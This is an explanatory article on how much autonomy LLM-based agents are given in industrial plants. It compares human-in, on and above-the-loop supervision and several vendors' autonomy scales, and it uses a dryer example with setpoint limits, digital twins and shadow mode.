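# Human-on-the-loop and human-above-the-loop autonomy levels for AI agents on the plant floor

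## What is a plant-floor AI agent, and what do "in", "on" and "above" the loop mean?

A plant-floor AI agent is software that pursues a goal in a factory or process plant by choosing and taking a series of actions through tools. The goal might be to keep a product dry enough to sell while using less steam, and the tools might be a database query, a maintenance form, or a command that changes a machine's temperature. Most recent examples run on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and can read alarm logs, procedures and sensor values and issue commands to other software. Engineers and vendors use a scale of autonomy levels to state what such an agent may do without a new human decision. They describe the person's part as being "in", "on" or "above" the loop.

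None of these terms has a settled industrial definition yet. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical and industrial equipment, has started a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718. As of June 2026, only the part on fundamentals was under way, and the part on autonomy levels was still in preparation (Legat, 2026, *Autonomous Agents in Control*). Meanwhile, vendors and researchers have published their own autonomy scales.

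Much of the debate about supervision concerns systems that few plants run today. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two engineers at a firm that builds industrial control systems, puts most deployments in the earliest phase, where an agent watches equipment, flags what looks abnormal and leaves the decision to a person. The trade publisher TechTarget likewise finds that agents do more coordination than control, routing work and looking up parts with little physical autonomy.

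### The layers of plant control

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the loop into three parts. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, acts on the process. If a hot-air dryer has a setpoint of 70 °C and the thermometer in its duct reads 69.4 °C, the controller opens the steam valve a little, and the loop starts again.

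A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads the sensors and drives the actuators directly, usually runs this loop. A supervisory layer sits above it. On a single site such as a refinery, this is typically a distributed control system (DCS), which sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their data. For assets spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, it is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Operators work at this layer, using screens to monitor the process and change setpoints. The next layer is production management software. It includes the manufacturing execution system, which handles recipes, schedules and work instructions, and the historian, a database of past process values. Business planning is the top layer.

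The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit.

| Layer | Its work at the dryer | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Measure the air temperature, move the steam valve | Continuous |
| PLC | Holds the air at its setpoint | Milliseconds to seconds |
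| SCADA or DCS | Shows the dryer to operators, raises alarms, passes setpoints down | Seconds to minutes |
| Production management software | Picks the recipe, schedules the batch, issues work orders | Seconds to days |
| Business planning | Matches orders, stock and purchasing | Days to months |
| Safety instrumented system (separate) | Cuts off the steam if the air becomes dangerously hot | No production cycle; acts when a limit is crossed |

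These figures are orders of magnitude. NIST gives a single range of milliseconds to minutes for the cycles of lower and supervisory loops, and five and sixty seconds as examples of how often a SCADA centre collects field data. The figures for production and business software come from the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, which summarises the ISA-95 standard for connecting business systems to control systems.

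Many documents number the layers, but the numbering varies and is unrelated to levels of autonomy. The OPC Foundation puts PLCs and distributed control systems at Level 2 and SCADA at Level 3. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, puts PLCs at Level 1 and SCADA at Level 2. Saying that an agent "works at Level 2" could therefore mean that it writes to a PLC or that it reads an operator's screen.

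### How an agent differs from a controller

The commonest industrial controller computes its output from the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measurement. In its proportional-integral form the rule is

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e*(*τ*) d*τ*

where *u* is the command to the valve and an engineer has picked the two gains, *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ. The first term reacts to the present error and the second to the error that has built up over time. The same history of measurements always gives the same command.

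Model-predictive control is more ambitious. At each cycle the controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict what several possible sequences of moves would do over the next *N* steps. It then looks for the sequence that minimises a cost such as

Σ [ (*y*ₖ − *r*)² + *λ*(Δ*u*ₖ)² ], summed over *k* = 1 … *N*,

subject to limits on temperature and valve position. Here *y*ₖ is the predicted temperature, *r* the setpoint, Δ*u*ₖ the change in the valve command, and *λ* a weight that penalises abrupt moves. The controller applies only the first move, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. It can open the steam valve before a wet load cools the air, provided that someone has given it a measurement of the incoming moisture. It plans ahead and respects limits, which makes it look rather like an agent. But engineers have written down in advance every variable it can weigh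 and every cost it can trade.

An LLM agent has no such closed list. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out its decision in the same notation that control engineers use. At time *t* the software assembles a prompt *p*ₜ from the plant's state, any detected fault, relevant plant documents and the reasons for which a checker rejected earlier attempts. The model then produces a candidate action

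*â*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *p*ₜ).

The main difference is the tilde, which means that the action is drawn at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different action tomorrow. The prompt is also different because it can hold anything that can be written as text. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) studies agents on an air-drying plant whose operators had learned that the drying unit could be in an abnormal cycle even when a status flag reported normal operation. An agent can be given that observation in plain words, but an engineer would have to turn it into a variable or a constraint before a model-predictive controller could use it.

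This flexibility also means that an LLM may name components that do not exist, propose moves the plant cannot make, or ignore an actuator's limits, so Vyas and colleagues consider it unsuitable as a direct controller. They leave the fast loop to conventional control and use the LLM as a supervisory planner, with a separate program that checks each proposal before anything moves. A remote LLM is also too slow for a process that needs a response within milliseconds, though it can serve decisions that allow tens of seconds.

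In practice, an agent tends to sit on top of controllers and change their targets. It chooses the target, *r*, and the PLC works out how to reach it. Vyas and colleagues say an agent adds nothing where a rule base already covers the problem or where the possible faults are few enough to list. A dryer whose only problem is temperature probably fits one of these cases. An agent becomes worth considering when the reason to change the temperature is in a shift log, a laboratory result or tomorrow's order book.

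CISA's broader definition of "agent" includes any software that processes data, makes decisions and starts autonomous actions using AI or machine-learning models, with or without a language model. Systems without a language model raise much the same questions about supervision, though they don't necessarily involve random sampling.

### Where an agent can connect

The harm an agent can do depends first on what it can reach. There are four main places to connect it, which differ in how much stands between its output and the equipment.

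The most limited connection only reads data. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* describes an agent at the drug maker Bayer that pulls production reports on request from the historian of a plant operating under pharmaceutical quality rules. Such an agent cannot move a valve, though it can still mislead a person. A channel that lets software into the control network to fetch data may also let other things in, so CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes selected data outwards and grants no standing access from outside.

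An agent can also raise a work order. It might check whether a spare part is in stock and which technician is free. TechTarget sees this kind of coordination as the near-term use. Krans and Idzikowski describe an agent that notices a machine's failures follow its operating cycles rather than the calendar, and recommends servicing it by cycle count. A technician still has to do the work, but that is a weaker safeguard if the agent is also allowed to postpone or close orders, since a bearing that nobody inspects can fail without any command from the software.

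An agent that can write to a setpoint can change the physical process. Joo and Kim gave agents this access on a working test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant conditions air for industrial dry rooms using commercial equipment controlled by a PLC. The agents read the plant's values and changed its setpoints through a single software path, while the PLC kept running the fast control loops.

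Control logic is the deepest connection of the four. It covers the program in the PLC and the gains in the formula above. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) describes a workflow in which an LLM designs and tunes controllers from a model of the process. In one example, it raised the proportional gain of a pressure loop from 1.0 to 1.5. The user can inspect a report and confirm the configuration. A simple range check on the setpoint will catch many wrong setpoints, but it will miss a wrong gain, which can make the process swing around a sensible target. Krans and Idzikowski treat unattended changes to live control logic as a longer-term prospect, and CISA advises operators to build in points for human intervention wherever AI updates such logic.

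An agent's capabilities are separate from its permissions at each of these points. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM agents in manufacturing, describes an architecture in which every tool has a defined function, a set input format and its own access permissions. A plant can restrict an agent to reading data even if the agent is able to retune a controller. Commands that reach equipment are still subject to its interlocks, which are conditions in the control system that block an action, such as starting the fan while the door is open.

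### Two loops and three modes

"Loop" had a meaning in control engineering before anyone applied it to people and AI, and the older meaning causes confusion. NIST uses "human in the loop" for a monitoring system in which sensors send readings to a station, a person interprets them and somebody then acts. The person interpreting the readings is part of the control loop (measure, compute, act), because without them nothing connects the sensors to the response.

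In debates about AI agents, "in", "on" and "above" the loop refer to the decision loop, which is slower than the control loop underneath it. The agent observes the plant and proposes a change, a person or a system authorises it, the change takes effect, and the result feeds the next decision. For a setpoint, this may happen a few times an hour, while the control loop repeats many times a minute or faster. In all three modes, the PLC moves the valves without an operator's approval, as it did before the agent was installed.

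Two variables are enough to tell the modes apart: what the person approves, which can be one action or a whole policy, and when.

| Mode | What the person approves | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | One action | Before it takes effect | The plant stays as it was |
| Human-on-the-loop | One action, by letting it stand | While it takes effect, or soon after | The change stands |
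| Human-above-the-loop | A policy: goals, limits and permissions | Before the agent acts, with a review of results afterwards | The agent keeps acting within the policy |

The last column is perhaps the most practical test. An inattentive person reduces production in the first mode, because good proposals wait in a queue, and fails to stop bad actions in the other two.

The boundaries between modes are less clear than the table suggests. A person on the loop also depends on a policy, since someone must have given the agent write access, but that person watches individual actions and can still stop or reverse them. A person above the loop may also read about individual actions in a log, but by then can change only the policy. One agent can also operate in more than one mode. For example, a plant can let it adjust temperatures freely within a range and require approval for anything outside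 that range.

Published sources do not always follow these distinctions. Fortune (2025) put factory agents, including a scheduling agent that can reshuffle shifts and reassign workers in real time, under the heading "human on the loop". In *Industrial Agentic AI Success Centers on the Evolving Role of People*, ABI Research analyst Martin recommends moving from in the loop to on the loop, with people intervening only when something unexpected occurs. That counts as "on" if an operator is watching and can spot the unexpected. If the software decides what is unexpected and calls for help, nobody is watching individual actions and the arrangement is closer to "above". CISA also uses "human-in-the-loop" broadly, to cover both recommendations that pass through a plant's ordinary change procedure and thresholds that bring a person in while an AI system is already changing the control logic. When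 a vendor uses one of these labels, it is worth asking exactly what the person approves and when.

### One dryer under each arrangement

Suppose the dryer runs at 70 °C and the product comes out slightly too moist. An agent with access to the moisture readings and production schedule works out that 74 °C would fix this.

With a human in the loop, the agent submits the change and gives its reason. The software holds the request until it has a recorded approval, as in the verification step Ren and colleagues describe. Meanwhile, the dryer stays at 70 °C. The operator may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the next load is sensitive to heat, and may refuse. If the operator approves, the setpoint moves to 74 °C and the PLC opens the steam valve.

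On the loop, the agent changes the setpoint to 74 °C straight away, a notice appears on the operator's screen, and the air begins to warm. The operator can put the setpoint back to 70 °C, and the dryer will cool again over the following minutes. This does not reverse any effect on product that has already passed through air that was too hot.

When a human is above the loop, an engineer sets the agent's limits in advance. In this case, the agent may choose any setpoint from 65 to 76 °C and move it by no more than 2 °C per ten minutes, and the engineer reads the log once a week. Limits like these, together with the plant conditions in which they apply, make up the agent's operating envelope. The target of 74 °C is within the allowed range, but a single jump of 4 °C would break the rate limit, so the agent has to ramp the setpoint steadily over twenty minutes. No operator approves the change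 or has to watch it.

At 2 °C per ten minutes, the agent can cross the range from 65 to 76 °C in 55 minutes. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute intervals, so the engineer's one approval could cover about a thousand changes before anyone reads the log. A weekly review comes too late to protect a particular batch, so the limits have to protect it. If the agent requests 78 °C, the software should refuse the command or pass it to a person, who is then back in the loop for that one action. Moving the limits is also a human decision. Russ Ford, who heads projects and automation at the control-system maker Honeywell, told BizTech (2026) that people should stay in the loop for changes to the operating envelope.

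Joo and Kim built such limits into the software that writes commands to the plant. Before any command reaches the plant, the code checks whether the setpoint is on the list for that run, whether the value is within its range, and whether a person has recently written to the plant. It then applies absolute limits, a maximum step size, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and records the result. It also records refusals. These checks are stricter than the dryer's rule. The cumulative limit catches a long drift made of small permitted steps, and the check for recent human changes presumably keeps the agent from overwriting what an operator has just done. The same code could support a human on the loop if an operator watches each change, or a human above the loop if someone only reads the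 log occasionally.

None of these arrangements lets the agent try 90 °C on the real dryer to see what happens. It may do so in an offline twin, because nothing it does there affects the dryer.

### Digital twins, sandboxes and shadow mode

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant or machine that is kept up to date with data. Agrawal, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin*, trace the idea to the physical replicas NASA used in the Apollo programme, then to a 2003 university course that described a "mirrored space model", and to a formal NASA definition in 2012. They also find that the term is still ambiguous, with some writers using it for a sophisticated predictive model and others for any digital representation.

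A widely used classification distinguishes digital models, digital shadows and digital twins by which data flows between the physical and digital objects are automatic. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a car. A design drawing is a digital model because it has no automatic link to any actual car. The dashboard display is a digital shadow because it follows the car's speed and mileage but changes neither. A digital twin in the strict sense also has an automatic flow back, so that a change in the digital object changes the car. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) defines the return flow more loosely, allowing recommendations or corrections as well as control. Other definitions have a different starting point. According to *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model* (2026), ISO 23247, the international standard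 for digital twins in manufacturing, identifies five elements of a framework, including data services and interfaces.

How an agent's use of a digital twin should be supervised depends on whether the twin can send commands to the plant. A twin of the dryer that only receives data might take in the current temperature, humidity and steam pressure and predict how moist the product would be at 74 °C. A wrong prediction does harm only if a person relies on it. A twin that can send commands is part of the control system. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one that turns plant data into events for LLM agents and passes the agents' commands to the automation equipment. If an agent enters 90 °C in such a twin, the dryer will heat toward 90 °C unless a limit or an interlock stops it.

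An offline twin sandbox is a twin in which an agent can act freely because no command can reach the real equipment. Under the strict classification, it is a digital shadow if live data still flow in and a digital model if they don't, rather than a digital twin. The distinction matters when a proposal grants an agent its highest level of autonomy "in the digital twin", because that permission may be harmless in an offline sandbox but very broad if commands can reach the equipment.

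The term "offline" can also mislead. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), the software runs each candidate move offline in a detailed twin before real deployment. Vyas and colleagues' checker similarly copies the plant's current state into a twin, simulates the effects of the proposed action and accepts or rejects it. In both cases, only the simulation is offline, because a proposal that passes goes on to the plant. A sandbox has no path to the plant, and the most convincing way to guarantee this is to leave out the connection. NIST lists unidirectional gateways, devices that let data travel one way only, among its measures for protecting control networks. A software setting that forbids writing is weaker because somebody can change it.

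People can still apply results from the sandbox in the plant. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents to refine control logic in such environments and log their reasoning, which engineers review before introducing anything into the plant. An agent might report, for example, that running the dryer at 90 °C halves the drying time. The engineer would have to ask what the model's prediction is based on, since all the data from the dryer was recorded at around 70 °C.

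Shadow mode is a way of running an agent in which it receives live data and forms proposals as usual, but the software records the proposals without carrying them out. It differs from a digital shadow, which is a model that follows the plant. For example, the log might show that at two o'clock the agent proposed raising the dryer to 74 °C, while the operators, who need not know about the proposal, left it at 70 °C. Engineers can later compare what the agent would have done with what the operators did. A similar method is to replay old records to an agent. Joo and Kim built nine test tasks this way, each using only data from up to the moment of the task.

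Both methods test the agent's judgement on real data without risk to the process, but neither can show what would have happened if its proposals had been carried out. If the agent proposes 74 °C and the operators keep the dryer at 70 °C, every later reading reflects the operators' choice, so the agent's next proposal is also based on a plant running at 70 °C. In a sandbox, the agent's actions do have consequences, but only those that the model predicts.

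## How do published scales divide autonomy into levels?

Published autonomy scales all run from a person doing the work to software doing it alone, but they differ in the number of levels and in what the levels measure. HiveMQ, a maker of industrial data software, uses four levels, the oil company ExxonMobil uses five, Siemens uses six, and the oldest well-known scale has ten. The dryer agent with a human above the loop is at Level 2 on one industrial scale and Level 4 on another. Both ratings are correct because some scales rank what an agent can do, others rank what its owner lets it do, and several mix the two.

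### Where the levels come from

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the shortened wording that later writers use, the levels describe how a person and a computer share one decision:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
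3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone and ignores the person.

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop. Level 7 is close to a human on the loop, as long as the person can still reverse the action. Level 6 has elements of both, because the person has a short time to object before the system acts, and the system goes ahead if they don't. A human above the loop has no obvious place on the list, because the list covers single decisions rather than policies. From Level 8 upwards, the descriptions cover how little the system tells the person and omit any limits that person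 may have set.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four functions that a machine can take over, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. At the dryer, sensors may collect the readings and software may estimate the product's moisture, while a person picks 74 °C and types it in. Automation is then high for the first two functions and absent from the last two, so an average of the four levels would match none of them.

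The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 car helps with steering or speed and a Level 2 car with both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver as a fallback within the conditions it was designed for. Level 5 removes those conditions. A Level 2 driver is therefore on the loop, and from Level 3 onwards nobody has to watch individual actions.

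Robotics also has a ten-step scale, which *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists from manual control through shared control and decision support to full automation. Supervisory control is the ninth step, so a robot that a person only oversees counts as highly autonomous.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, turns the loop labels into a four-level scale. Under "human control", the software only assists and starts nothing without a user's confirmation. "Human-in-the-loop" software acts semi-autonomously but cannot complete a task without a person. "Human-on-the-loop" software normally finishes tasks alone while people supervise. They cannot step in at every point, but they can correct or override a decision afterwards, as with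 an email spam filter. "Human-out-of-the-loop" software, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, acts alone even when something goes wrong, and people decide only whether to use it and perhaps how to set it up.

Poretschkin and colleagues adapted these levels from a 2016 paper by Nothwang and others, who called the top one "complete autonomy". Neither name fits the vacuum cleaner very well, because its owner may have fenced off a room and set the hours. That would make the owner a human above the loop in a small way.

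The phrase "above the loop" is newer and comes from management writing. In McKinsey's *The agentic organization*, which Sukharevsky, Krivkovich, Gast and colleagues published in September 2025, people sit mostly above the loop to direct outcomes, and enter it where human contact matters. The examples include a bank's mortgage process and the modernisation of old software. McKinsey's 2026 article *Taking a human-centered approach to the agentic AI future* advises organisations to decide where people stay in the loop and where they move above it. "Above" here describes a manager's place in a company rather than control of valves or setpoints.

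A limited search of the web and research preprints found no use of the term "human-above-the-loop" for industrial control, so its first use there can't yet be credited to anyone. Plant engineers have long applied the idea by setting limits within which equipment runs unattended, but the label seems to come from another field.

### The industrial scales, level by level

HiveMQ's scale, which Manditereza describes in *Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, sorts agents by the risk of what they may do. A Level 1 agent monitors operating data and alerts people. A Level 2 agent recommends a change that a qualified person must approve before it is made. A Level 3 agent decides and acts alone, within strict limits on parameters and operating conditions. A Level 4 agent coordinates several systems and makes significant changes without anyone's approval at the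 time.

Manditereza would start nearly every new agent at Level 1. Level 4 is for agents that have performed reliably across varied conditions, with guardrails that prevent hazardous states and a complete record of what the agent did and why. Much of the testing takes place in a digital twin, where the agent handles thousands of simulated upsets and equipment faults before it works on the live plant.

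The four definitions leave out who supervises the agents. Elsewhere in the article, Manditereza calls for qualified operators to supervise in real time when a high-risk agent adjusts parameters by itself, which puts a human on the loop at Level 3. Production managers oversee agents that coordinate whole production lines. They check whether the agents are meeting business goals and widen or narrow their authority, which is much closer to a human above the loop.

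XMPro, which sells software for running industrial agents, scores them from 1 to 5. *Human Agency Controls*, by XMPro's chief executive, van Schalkwyk, explains the scores. At 1, a person does the work with AI as a basic tool. At 2, the AI recommends while the person keeps authority, and at 3 they share decisions as partners. At 4, the AI manages most of the operation and needs a person only at critical decision points, and at 5 it handles the task entirely. The company calls this a Human Agency Score, after a measure from Stanford University, but has reversed the numbering to match the driving levels, so a higher score means less human agency.

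Van Schalkwyk recommends level 3 as the default because it was the preferred level in 45.2 per cent of the 104 occupations that the Stanford researchers surveyed. Level 5 was preferred in only 1.9 per cent. These figures can help a company plan how people will work with agents, but they don't show whether an operator at any given level would notice a bad setpoint.

At ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose five Allowed Autonomy Levels, each with a nickname for the person's part:

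- **A1, "hands on".** The agent does one bounded job when a person calls on it.
- **A2, "instructions on".** It gives advice, and people carry out whatever they accept.
- **A3, "eyes on".** It carries out work of several steps under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other way to limit harm.
- **A4, "mind on".** People set goals, success criteria and limits beforehand and deal with exceptions. They do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
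- **A5, "mind off".** The organisation authorises a policy, and the agent makes and executes decisions within it without intervention.

A3 covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control, because either approval or reversibility is enough to meet it. A4 and A5 both put people above the loop. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3.

Siemens' *Beyond Automation* rates whole factories on six levels, numbered from 0 like the levels of driving automation for cars. At Level 0 people work with manual tools, and at Level 1 computer-controlled machine tools run specific programs. At Level 2 machines run continuously while people monitor them and handle every exception. At Level 3 AI takes over maintenance and minor exceptions, with an operator who is "disengaged but ready". At Level 4 the factory plans and programs itself, rewriting its automation when a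 new job arrives, while people focus on the performance of the whole system. At Level 5, "manufacturing as a service", the factory also learns and reconfigures its production lines and network of partners as demand changes, with a person as "orchestrator".

Siemens sees a "trust chasm" between Levels 3 and 4, because authority over decisions passes from people to the system there. It places most industry leaders at Level 3 already, which is hard to reconcile with Krans and Idzikowski's view that most agent deployments only monitor and notify. Part of the difference may be that they count different things, since a factory could reach Siemens' Level 3 with predictive maintenance software that nobody would call an agent. Siemens also sells the digital twins it presents as the way to reach higher levels, so its estimate of where customers stand deserves some caution.

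ABB, another large automation supplier, has published a target rather than a scale. In *How autonomous are today's industrial systems?*, Wiese observes that industry has no equivalent of the driving levels endorsed by the US road safety agency, and proposes Level 3 of that driving scale as a fair and achievable target. In engineering, a Level 3 system would do an entire configuration task by itself, using a worldwide pool of optimised device settings. In operations, the operator would have to be ready to take back control whenever the system requests it.

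The survey of industrial agents by Ren and colleagues ranks agents by capability on five levels. A Level 1 agent retrieves documents, makes calculations and drafts reports, while people choose the procedure and make the final decisions. At Level 2 it completes well-defined tasks alone and needs help with anything outside them. A Level 3 agent can handle a whole scenario, such as diagnosing faults in complex equipment, although people generally still confirm safety-critical operations. At Level 4 it coordinates several processes, while people supervise major failures, high-risk operations and anything outside the authorised envelope. Level 5 differs in that the agent improves its own knowledge and strategies from experience, subject to validation and human governance. Because the scale ranks capability, a Level 5 agent could in principle have more supervision than a Level 2 agent.

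The table compares the highest level of each scale and gives a rating for the dryer agent on each one. The ratings follow from a literal reading of the definitions. None of the companies has rated such an agent.

| Scale | What the agent does at the top | What the person does at the top | Where the top level runs | The dryer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ (Manditereza), 1–4 | Coordinates systems and makes significant changes | Oversees results, reviews the record | Live plant, after validation | 3 |
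| XMPro (van Schalkwyk), 1–5 | Handles a routine task entirely | Takes no part in the task | Live operations, inside fixed safety limits | 4 |
| ExxonMobil (Zheng and colleagues), A1–A5 | Makes and executes decisions within a policy | Sets the policy beforehand | Live operations, in selected cases | A4 |
| Siemens, 0–5 | Runs and reconfigures the factory | Sets business goals, orchestrates | Live factory, after planning in a twin | Rates factories, not agents |
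| ABB (Wiese), target of Level 3 only | Runs the process until it needs help | Stands ready to take over | Live plant | 3, if it hands over when stuck |
| Ren and colleagues, 1–5 | Improves its own strategies | Governs and validates the changes | Live plant, as a future prospect | 2 |

The top level of each of these scales extends beyond simulation, unlike in some other proposals. HiveMQ uses the digital twin as a test that an agent must pass. Siemens uses it continuously. Agents run "what-if" simulations in the twin to find the best plan, which the system then carries out on the real equipment.

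### Why one agent gets several numbers

HiveMQ and XMPro place an agent that only monitors equipment at opposite ends of their scales. HiveMQ puts it at Level 1, the lowest, because it cannot affect the process however badly it reasons. XMPro lists "standard monitoring" as an example of Level 5, the highest, because no person needs to take part. HiveMQ ranks agents by the harm they could do, and XMPro ranks them by the share of the task they do alone. Both criteria are sensible, but a purchasing manager who asks two suppliers for "a low-level agent" could receive very different products.

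The dryer agent gets its levels for similar reasons. Ren and colleagues rank the breadth and difficulty of the work, and keeping one product's moisture steady on one machine is a narrow task. HiveMQ, XMPro and ExxonMobil give more weight to the agent making changes without anyone's approval. The level is still not always clear, because van Schalkwyk gives process optimisation as an example of Level 3, but his description of Level 4 fits an agent that acts by itself within set limits.

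Suppose that after a bad batch the engineer requires an operator to approve every setpoint change. The software, including its model and tools, stays the same. The agent's level drops from 3 to 2 on HiveMQ's scale, from A4 to A3 on ExxonMobil's, and from 4 to 2 on XMPro's. Its level doesn't change on the scale of Ren and colleagues, because the agent can still do everything it could do before.

Level 3 causes particular trouble because so many authors have borrowed it from cars, where a Level 3 driver may look away from the road. Siemens and ABB both keep this feature, since Siemens's operator is disengaged and ABB's waits for a request. Van Schalkwyk also equates his Level 3 with the car's, but describes it as "conditional automation with active oversight", which is closer to what a Level 2 driver does. At ExxonMobil, A3 means "eyes on". An operator who moves between plants could be at Level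 3 in each but have to watch the agent in only some of them.

### Capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues think the usual analogy with cars is partly to blame, because it combines technical capability and permitted autonomy in one progression. They prefer an analogy with employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need approval first. They therefore rate each agent's capability and permitted autonomy separately.

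The capability rating runs from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognises patterns or reasons in simple ways, like a vision model that labels objects. A C2 system reasons well enough to advise people, for instance on maintenance. A C3 agent, or "junior operator", can plan, use tools and finish a task that a person has defined, such as analysing a particular dataset. A C4 agent, or "senior operator", can start from a goal, such as producing a market report, and work out which data and analyses it needs. A C5 agent can monitor itself, adapt, and run an operation over long periods, like a plant manager.

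Reviewers first rate the capability, which sets the highest permission they may consider, from A1 for C1 up to A5 for C5. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether actions are reversible and who is accountable. If it is not, they lower the permission, as far as A1 if necessary. In the rare case where even A1 is too risky, the application needs a redesign.

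ExxonMobil has applied this to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Each of its component agents is at C3, but together they can detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data.

The other system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It is C3 because it queries databases, reads drawings and calculates equipment sizes, but its permission is A2 and it only gives advice. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement, and there is no independent record to check them against. An engineer also cannot undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

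These cases show that the two ratings can differ in practice. They are weaker evidence about the plant floor, because neither agent controls equipment, and Zheng and colleagues leave a proper evaluation of the framework to future work. Their one comment on process control is that a coding agent's changes to a software repository count as reversible, but an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process do not. If so, a process agent can have A3 permission only with approval of its actions or some other protection against harm, and the operator's ability to put the setpoint back would not be enough.

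The rule that capability caps permission is more debatable. The PLC at the dryer has almost no capability by the C scale's standards, yet it moves the steam valve all day without human approval. A PLC is not an AI agent, but the same reasoning applies to a small model that trims one setpoint by half a degree. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling.

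Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set no such ceiling in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels do not depend on the technology, they describe how one agent, given the same model, tools and request, would behave at each level. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. An approver, at Level 4, is involved only when the consequences are serious.

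They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act at all. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. The distinction is useful in a plant because the owner can restrict either one. Removing the dryer agent's write access reduces its agency, while leaving the access in place and requiring approval reduces its autonomy. The scale is less suitable for plants as it stands because the "user" may be another AI agent, so the approver need not be a person.

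IIoT World reports on software from HighByte, an industrial data company, in which AI proposes about 80 per cent of the configuration work and an operator accepts or rejects each change. The software also has a fully autonomous mode, but HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said of it, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

Tests tend to obscure the difference between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. It also describes a scale by Morris and others on which, reasonably, higher autonomy becomes possible as AI grows more capable. If a vendor calls its product a "Level 4 agent" because of its test scores, the plant still has to decide how much autonomy to allow it.

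### Diagnosing, deciding and acting

A single permission level can also hide differences within one agent. ExxonMobil's oil-field system writes its own database queries and extracts signs of failure from reports without anyone directing each step. In the terms of Parasuraman and his co-authors, it has a good deal of autonomy in acquiring and analysing information, some in choosing an action, since it recommends findings, and none in carrying one out. Its A2 rating reflects the restrictions on deciding and acting, but not the autonomy in gathering and analysis, which matters to anyone worried about a misleading diagnosis.

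The first three levels of HiveMQ's scale add these functions in turn. Level 1 automates monitoring and analysis, Level 2 adds proposing a decision, and Level 3 adds acting on it. Level 4 adds no new function but lets the agent work across more systems and make larger changes. Most of the levels in Ren and colleagues' scale also differ in scope, widening from one task to a scenario to several linked processes.

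Sources disagree about whether the lowest levels involve agents at all. BizTech quotes the view that a system which only makes recommendations "is an adviser, not an agent". By that definition, systems at ExxonMobil's A2 and HiveMQ's first two levels are not agents. But Zheng and colleagues warn that an A2 agent can make people's decisions worse without ever acting. For example, a maintenance engineer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may replace a good bearing and leave the failing one in place.

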